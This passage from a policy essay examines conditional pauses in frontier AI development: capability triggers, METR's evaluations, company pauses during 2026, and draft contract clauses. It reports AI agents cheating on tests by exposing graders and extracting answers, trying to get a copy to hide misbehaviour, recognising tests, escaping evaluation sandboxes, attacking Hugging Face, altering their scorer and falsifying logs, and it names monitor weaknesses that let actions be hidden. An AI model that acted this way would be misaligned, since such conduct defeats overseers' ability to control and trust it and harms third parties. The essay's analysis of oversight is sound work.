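|---|---|
| Two months of growth between tests | about 71 |
| The same, plus one month to analyse the result and decide | about 59 |
| The same, plus a test that draws out only half of the model's real ability | about 30 |

A trigger at 30 stops the work about seven months before the measured capability would reach 100. Stopping that early is expensive, and a developer will argue that its model is nowhere near dangerous, which may look true until shortly before the model becomes dangerous. The example also assumes smooth growth. In practice, a developer trains a new model and then measures its capability, which may be much higher than the trend suggested.

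METR gains time by extending its risk assessments to models that have not been built yet. Its report on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, concluded that further incremental development of similar models was also unlikely to pose risks from automated research or from a model that copies itself and escapes control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later, METR mainly had to check that the new model was on trend and that nothing important had changed in its design, its training incentives or what it was able to act on. This approach is sensible, but it works only while each new model is a small step from the last.

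### Three readings of one model

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way and got three very different results, depending on how it treated the model's cheating.

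| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would grade it on. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

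If a law had required a pause at 40 hours, OpenAI could have continued under the figure in the first row but would have had to stop under the figure in the second. METR considers none of the three figures robust, partly because its test suite contains few very long tasks, and it regards any reading above about 16 hours as unreliable. OpenAI had given METR a version of the model without safeguards and the model's raw chain of thought, so poor access doesn't explain the problem.

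METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI. The judgement may well be right, but a pause that depends on it no longer has a numerical trigger that anyone can check.

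### Models that recognise tests

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or hide what it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

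METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch such clumsy misconduct, it would probably also catch something worse, like a model that systematically sought power. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but it makes behaviour very hard to use as a trigger for a pause, since either an increase in misconduct or a sharp fall could be a sign of danger. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that has learned to hide it, and that doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

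The evidence so far doesn't suggest that models are scheming on a large scale. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue any goal beyond the task itself. But he said it was very difficult to learn from tests how a model would behave in other settings.

Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release but got four, according to NPR. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio tested less than it would have liked. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice and that he expected this to get worse. Four days of testing can establish only a rather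 low lower bound on what a model can do.

### A trial with novices

The most direct way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons is to watch people work with it. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site did something close to this with harmless materials. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code.

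About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people.

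This is better evidence than any quiz, and it should make people more sceptical of claims that a model can guide a beginner because it scores well on biology questions. But only a few participants in either group finished, so the trial could have missed an effect that mattered. The result would not trigger a pause under a rule that requires proof of danger, but it would if the rule required the developer to rule out a doubling of a beginner's chances, because the estimated range includes a doubling.

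The trial also shows that good evidence takes a long time to produce. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced the models the participants used. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of a 2026 model. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would be pausing for most of the year.

### Who has to prove what

When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In 2025 several developers took on that burden themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that the developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

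OpenAI did much the same for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution as having "high" capability. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level, and on 1 September it named Astra as its first model at that level. A pause rule that required a firm finding would have taken effect about three weeks later than one that required only that the company could not rule out the danger.

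In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the system card describing the risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are compatible, since giving a capable group substantial help is different from helping with a new kind of weapon. But the same evidence would have crossed a threshold set at "significant uplift", which shows how much the result depends on where a company sets its threshold.

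A law could put the burden on developers in every case, as drug regulation does. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examine this idea as approval regulation, in which a company must do a minimum amount of experimentation and the government decides whether to grant a licence based at least partly on the results. They give several reasons to think a simple version would suit frontier AI poorly. One difficulty is that a drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated use, whereas a general model has no single use and its developer keeps changing it.

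Some researchers would go further and halt development whenever a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. The developer would have to show that it had considered all the serious ways a model could cause harm, that its test tasks were a fair substitute for real tasks, and that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability. Few developers could do this today, so the rule would probably amount to an immediate pause.

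A ceiling on risk is a compromise, because it forces assessors to express their doubt as a number. An assessor who can't rule out a disaster has to report a higher figure than one who can. The AI Futures Project bases its example, a ceiling of about 1 percent a month, on what it thinks the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China. The group assumes three frontier companies and a total risk of AI takeover of around 40 percent, which it admits is enormous, down from 75 percent with no slowdown. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The group would average the estimates of several assessors, but no existing method can reliably distinguish a monthly risk of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. A company near the ceiling would have a strong incentive to press for the lower estimate.

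### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a trigger that doesn't require estimating the danger. For each new generation of model, the developer would publish the time to build and the time to check. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access took to finish a review whose contents it had fixed in advance. The review would cover what the model can now do, what it can no longer be trusted with, and what remains unexplained.

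Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI speeds up research so much that a company builds a new model every month, while the one review team needs two months for each. After a year, the company has built twelve models and the team has finished five reviews. Each new model builds on others that nobody has properly examined. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog of unresolved findings "review debt".

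Under this proposal, the developer would state beforehand which checks it must complete before taking the next important step, and would pause until it had completed them. This has an advantage over the fixed wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for using a new model in research, which would end whether or not anyone had finished the work. The proposal doesn't claim that danger begins when building becomes faster than checking, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

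The weak point is the definition of a finished review. A company can start the first clock late, or ask for so narrow a review that the second one stops early. Under the proposal, an outside supervisor would keep both clocks and an independent body would define what counts as complete. Even a completed review can miss a problem. OpenAI's engineers needed two months to grasp what their agents had been doing, and a team could have completed every planned check during that time without noticing anything, because nobody had planned to look for a message board.

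### The case for stopping without a trigger

People who want to stop now think all these repairs address the wrong problem. PauseAI, a movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a halt to training the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Protesters at one of its events in San Francisco carried signs reading "When in doubt, pause", which applies the "cannot rule out" trigger to the whole field at once.

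The uncertainty gives them a strong argument. In the example above, a test that might understate a model's ability by half lowered the trigger from 59 to 30. METR's usual reading for GPT-5.6 Sol had an upper bound about three and a half times the estimate, and allowing for that error would lower the trigger to about 17. The trigger has to fall further as measurements get worse, and at some point the models already in use are above it. Someone who supports a conditional pause with an adequate safety margin then has to explain why it shouldn't start today.

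A conditional pause also comes too late if a model does its damage before anyone has a test result, either by escaping during training or by deliberately doing badly on the test. In 2023 supporters of conditional pauses thought a model was extremely unlikely to do either before it was capable enough to trigger an ordinary capability test. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that harder to believe, because OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment during an evaluation. It was a partial failure of the kind sceptics had predicted, since the agents did not take their own weights and people were able to stop them.

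*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, starts from the point that progress on safety takes time and that developers need enough of it at every stage. A late trigger leaves the least time for safety work at the stage where the models are most dangerous. The pause could also be short, because other developers may soon reach the same capability with better methods.

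Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, put a version of this view into a bill they unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Companies that tried to evade it could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders compared AI development to driving fast towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Some employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome"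 of the current path, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The bill's pause has a condition for resuming development but no trigger, so it can begin without a test, although the ban does need one. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release describes a system that exceeds human performance in most domains. Someone could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the first definition, but the second is clearly harder to meet. Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, which is about the hardest ability to test for safely. Once the pause ended, the new agency would monitor models for dangerous capabilities and approve them before deployment.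 Stopping first would give people more time to develop good tests, but the sponsors would eventually depend on those tests as much as anyone else.

### The reply from evidence and consent

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He objects to treating the risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully developers train and test their models. If so, a general halt would punish careful and careless developers alike, and give up medical advances because of a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

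Unlike the first two reasons, the third reason and the promise to stop depend on tests. If tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do, it is unclear what evidence would change his mind before an accident did. A developer that gives this reply ought to say in advance which result would make it stop.

The argument from consent is that a pause needs broad agreement to start and to last, and an unconditional pause doesn't have it. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, noted that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Sanders-Casar bill had little chance in Congress at the time.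 A documented finding about a particular model is easier to rally people around than a general fear, and it gives a court or legislature evidence to examine.

This is probably the stronger half of the reply, but opinion can shift quickly. *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), an article in the government technology outlet MeriTalk, reported that Sanders' office cited that summer's incidents to justify the bill. Those incidents were observed misconduct, the one kind of evidence in the table that needs no test and reliably gets attention. If the public will accept a pause only after something has gone wrong, the most practical improvement may be to make sure that developers report failures while they are still small.

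## Whether companies stop when stopping is costly

In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that agents in the company's test systems were leaving each other messages on an improvised board, and that some had reached the internet without permission. The failure was still small at that point. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the service the agents were using, but the agents built a new one within days once evaluations restarted, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The main attack on Hugging Face began the next day.

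OpenAI took another twelve days to understand that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. An internal alert followed on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July, and it admitted this publicly on 21 July. By then the agents, with no person directing their individual steps, had also broken into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

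At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research examined what the agents had done. They confirmed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that, contrary to the usual account, the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test without solving it, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. But METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and its terms of reference excluded the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own inquiry and OpenAI's planned repairs. So only OpenAI has explained why its staff didn't stop the agents in May or June. The company concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

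The staff on call in June had the evidence and presumably the power to stop the evaluation, but apparently no rule required them to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company has since introduced. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a small-scale conditional pause, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule would probably have stopped the evaluation in June, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

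### Twelve pauses and delays

Nearly everything the public knows about the year's other pauses comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI explained its August stops in the post just mentioned, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic described its halted tests in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and Amodei listed later steps in his November essay. Two entries come from press reports. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* covers Meta's delay.

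| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | Length | Outside verification | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic | February to June, by Amodei's account | Anyone could see that it was not on sale | Unclear |
| Internal use of a long-running OpenAI model | Unwanted behaviour by the model | OpenAI | Unclear | None reported | New tests, a stronger model and better safeguards |
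| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and early results from Astra | OpenAI | Two weeks | None reported | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | OpenAI | Until 28 August | None reported | New security requirements, and evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Astra's release, and work on Astra below a new security standard | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber ability | OpenAI, under its safety framework | 7 August to 1 September for the release; longer for some of the work | None reported | Safeguards adequate for the critical level |
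| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Apparently, break-ins by its own models during tests | Anthropic | Several weeks | None reported | Unclear |
| Release of a Meta Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Unclear | None reported | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October | None reported | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
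| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI | Open-ended | None reported | Unclear |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | None | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | A mention in its share prospectus | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |
| General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Weaknesses in detecting misuse | Anthropic | Open-ended | Anyone can see what is on sale | Better misuse classifiers |
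| Use of each new frontier model in Anthropic's capabilities research | The end of the model's training | Anthropic | 14 days | None reported | The time runs out |

### How OpenAI restarted

OpenAI says the stop on internal use ended well. A model built to work alone for very long periods had disproved a mathematical conjecture, but in limited internal use it did things that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence of its agents' role in the attack. It credited the good outcome to limited use and close monitoring, but monitoring in its research systems had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

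After the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked the workloads one by one and gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to more isolated systems. Smaller training runs continued while the largest was paused. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, as saying in mid-August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The largest run restarted on 28 August.

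On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level and, in the same post, that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some of the evidence came from a simulation based on the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The test is relevant to a restart, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and judged the result. METR had also already warned that a sharp fall in misconduct can mean a model has learned to hide it.

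About three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had designed its August controls so that a single compromise would not open a path to the internet. Either the controls did not yet cover that system or they did not work. But OpenAI reacted much faster than in the summer, when about two months passed between the first signs and the stop. Press Trust of India dated the September escape to the 20th, and OpenAI counts its pause from the same day.

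OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, but if its dates are right, at least some of the work had stopped five days earlier. The pause looked like a response to bad publicity because OpenAI had disclosed a few hours before the announcement that its agents had misbehaved on government websites that summer, for instance by finding developer keys at the Department of Education (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026).

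The company said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that includes no test and leaves OpenAI as the only judge. During the pause, it had teams of its agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's conclusion that agents had no easy way of getting online without the monitors noticing. This does not rule out difficult routes, or escapes that the monitors would notice only once they had begun. The restart apparently became public only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to think the pause was still in force.

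### How Anthropic used its delays

Anthropic probably gave up more by delaying Mythos than by any of its other delays. Amodei wrote in October that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding its Mythos models back, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Although the company withheld Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group got access to it on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

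The halt to cyber evaluations came after Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts for incidents like OpenAI's. It found three, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic deserves credit for looking for evidence against itself. The search also shows how long such incidents can go unnoticed when nobody looks for them.

Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus of 26 October, a month before Amodei's essay made it news. The company said it had recently put off pretraining a new base model for "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes Anthropic for presenting the delay to investors as a risk and later to everyone else as leadership on safety. But the critic believes the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal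 risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence of the delay than the essay.

Anthropic says it has meanwhile found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and security, and that more than 100 others will follow. The hold on releases is harder to assess because Anthropic might not have planned another release for some time anyway. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay.

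The 14-day bar is the only one of the twelve that will recur automatically. Amodei calls it an experiment. He suggested that an evaluator could judge which research is exempt as safety work but did not say that anyone checks. *Same Song, New Ticker* draws a comparison with the coding agents that the critic runs every day under written rules. One agent twice ignored a rule in capital letters, and the critic concluded that only a block in the software is reliable. Anthropic could likewise set its systems to refuse capabilities teams' requests for the new model for 14 days and let METR see the log of exceptions.

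### Rules, incidents and pressure

Only the stop on Astra clearly followed a rule that the company had written beforehand. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Even so, OpenAI interpreted the framework leniently. The 2025 version called for halting further development at the critical level, but OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security standard. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed that Astra had reached that level. By the time it announced that Astra had, it had also decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so development never stopped completely.

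Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic had already held back the release of Mythos Preview for much the same reason, so the claim is true only if slowing a model means slowing its development. None of Anthropic's stops appears to have been required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since February has required a delay in only two narrow situations.

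Misconduct by models triggered more of the stops than anything else. It led OpenAI to withdraw the long-running model, halt reinforcement learning twice in August and pause in September, and it apparently led Anthropic to halt evaluations. The influence of public pressure is harder to trace because the pressure was constant from July onwards. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, so by then the company had legal as well as moral reasons to be careful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thinks that Anthropic's hand is sometimes forced "in ways that are not obvious".

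None of the twelve appears to have withdrawn a product that customers were already using. Anthropic did suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, but only to comply with export controls. Companies also kept releasing new products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, which was two days into its own pause if the start date it gave is correct. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic.

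As far as outsiders can tell, nobody outside the companies ordered any of the twelve pauses or had the power to prolong one. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of Astra's delay, so the government was told of a decision the company had already made. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, and training had already been running for three weeks. An outside supervisor with the authority to stop training could have insisted on checking the repairs first.

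### The case that the restraint is real

Some of the stops set the companies back considerably against their competitors. Amodei pointed out that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. Google did not wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The safeguards a company adds during a pause can also set back its work more than the pause does. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what it monitors. If the company has a fixed amount of computing power and monitors all of its work, it can do about one-sixth less. After 12 weeks it has lost two weeks of work, as much as in the August pause, and it keeps losing work for as long as the monitoring continues. In practice, the computing power needed for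 monitoring varies a lot between workloads, and the company can buy more chips. But a company that only wanted good publicity would probably have chosen a measure that slowed its work less. Fortune (2026) reported experts' estimates that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

Anthropic had also held models back years before its stock market listing. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

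In February 2025, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, his safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He postponed the release, and after almost a week of tests the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. The delay followed the company's written policy, but it was a fairly easy case because the tests came out the way the company hoped.

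GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example because the tests came out badly. OpenAI had a model ready or nearly ready for sale, found that it did not reliably stay within its instructions, and reportedly gave up the release without setting a new date. This case and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months are the strongest evidence that companies will accept a serious loss. But both companies withheld the models from customers and may still have been able to use them internally.

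### The case that it was brief and selective

Sceptics can answer that even with a six-week pause, Anthropic would make more progress in a year than it did at its earlier pace. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reported. At that rate, if all that work stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Only pretraining actually stopped. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and even at the low end the year's progress would be about 15 percent greater than at the old pace.

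Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day the essay appeared, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as expensive. This is weak evidence, though, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

The companies also stopped selectively, mostly pausing work that customers never see, and each decided for itself when it had done enough. People familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said in November that both had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale. If so, holding back a release does not reduce the risk of accidents inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

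Outsiders also can't rule out ordinary reasons for a delay. A training run may start late because a data centre isn't ready or an earlier experiment failed, and a company could then describe the delay as caution. One commenter on X accused Anthropic of doing this. There is no evidence for the accusation, and the prospectus is some evidence against it, though not conclusive.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the changes of pace in August were "a good first step". He wanted pacing across the frontier to be predictable and verifiable, and serious preventive controls still seemed to him to be missing. The escape at OpenAI a few weeks later supports his view of the controls.

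On balance, the evidence suggests that companies do stop, since OpenAI is unlikely to have invented a series of embarrassing security failures. The evidence that they will stay stopped for as long as the danger lasts is much weaker. Apart from the releases of Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, the completed stops whose length is known lasted weeks at most, and OpenAI restarted its largest run shortly before another escape.

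### What would settle it

A record of the decisions not to stop would probably be the most informative. The public knows about the choice of 27 June only because an attack followed it, and there may have been many similar choices that ended harmlessly. Suppose that a company's monitors raise 200 serious alerts in a year and it stops work after 5 of them. The company may have judged well or been very reluctant to stop, and a reader who hears only about the 5 can't tell which. An evaluator could tell by reviewing a random sample of the other 195.

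Pausing a large training run frees many chips, and computing records would show how the company used them. If safety teams used them, the pause produced safety research as well as extra time, but if capabilities teams used them for smaller experiments, the company mostly rearranged its work. Amodei wrote in September that pausing made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time, so he should welcome a published account of how Anthropic used the time in any pause.

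Outsiders would also need to know whether a pause had fixed the underlying problem. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably work. OpenAI found evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden methods. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was too short for most such inquiries, and a company that waited for the result would have to stop for considerably longer.

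Anthropic's next decision is due in January 2027. Amodei says the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Anthropic could make this claim easier to test by publishing beforehand what its security and alignment work must achieve, and by asking METR to confirm whether the work has met those goals. If it fell short, extending the delay while Google and OpenAI kept training would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks. If training starts on the new date and the company says only that it is satisfied, outsiders will know little more than they do now.

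## A conditional pause written out clause by clause

When Anthropic decides in January whether to start training, outsiders will have no written rule for judging whether it decided correctly. The twelve clauses below illustrate what such a rule could contain. No company or legislature has adopted them, and the numbers in them are there only to make the example specific.

The clauses form a contract that each developer signs with an outside supervisor, because a contract can take effect sooner than a law. The supervisor is an independent organisation that developers pay for through a pooled fund. It has a small team inside each developer and a five-member board that makes the larger decisions.

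### The clauses

> Clause 1 (coverage). The contract binds any signatory that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers the training, testing, internal use and release of every such model.

The contract covers tests because a tester who tries to draw out a dangerous ability may cause real harm. *Coordinated Pausing* compares some tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. A contract that covered only release would be easier to check, because anyone can see what is on sale, but it would miss everything that happens before then. Companies sometimes hold back internal use too. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

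The computing threshold will go out of date. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, as The Decoder describes it, calls for its thresholds to be reviewed at least once a year and eventually based on capability, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power in the future.

> Clause 2 (trigger). A pause starts if a model completes at least 40 percent of the supervisor's tasks in cyberattack, weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, and the supervisor has not approved safeguards for that level. A pause also starts if a model gets into a system its developer did not allow it to use.

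The first sentence is an if-then commitment with a number. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer instead uses the words "substantial chance", which are closer to what people fear but leave more to argue about. However, a developer can train its model to stay just below a number. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests private test questions and long tests that involve people, which are harder to game. The second sentence doesn't depend on a score, so it can catch dangers that nobody wrote a test for.

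> Clause 3 (inconclusive evidence). If the 95 percent margin of error around a score includes the threshold, the model counts as having crossed it. The developer may ask for a longer test, and the pause ends if the new margin is entirely below the threshold. If nobody can tell whether a model got into a forbidden system, both sides assume it did.

The developer therefore bears the burden of proof. If the supervisor had to prove the danger instead, there would be fewer needless pauses, but the developer would benefit from a bad test, since a short test has a wide margin of error and proves little. Under this clause a wide margin leads to a pause, so the developer has a reason to pay for a better test. The "dead man's handle", one of fifty older safeguards that Rosenbacke and colleagues collect, works on a similar principle by stopping a train if the driver lets go. The margin of error doesn't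 account for a model that deliberately does badly on the test, which remains a serious gap.

> Clause 4 (decision). The supervisor's board decides by majority, within ten days of the first sign, whether a trigger has occurred. It publishes each member's vote and reasons, even when it decides not to act. If it misses the deadline, the work stays stopped and the developer may appeal at once.

The developer's chief executive could decide faster and would know more, but would also have to explain the lost revenue to shareholders. Outsiders can hardly judge a technical dispute in ten days without their own technical staff, which the pooled fund would have to pay for. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own every important decision, because committees tend to make it unclear who is responsible. But one person is easier to pressure than five, so this clause keeps the committee and makes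 its members' votes public.

> Clause 5 (access). The supervisor has employee-like access to models, records and staff, and may interview staff in private. It keeps its own activity logs, which the models cannot alter. It publishes a list of anything the developer withholds.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, according to a UN panel's brief that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. A supervisor who relied on those logs would have had a false record of what the agents did. Developers would prefer to hand over summaries, which protect trade secrets better, but a supervisor who reads only summaries can find only the problems that the developer has already noticed.

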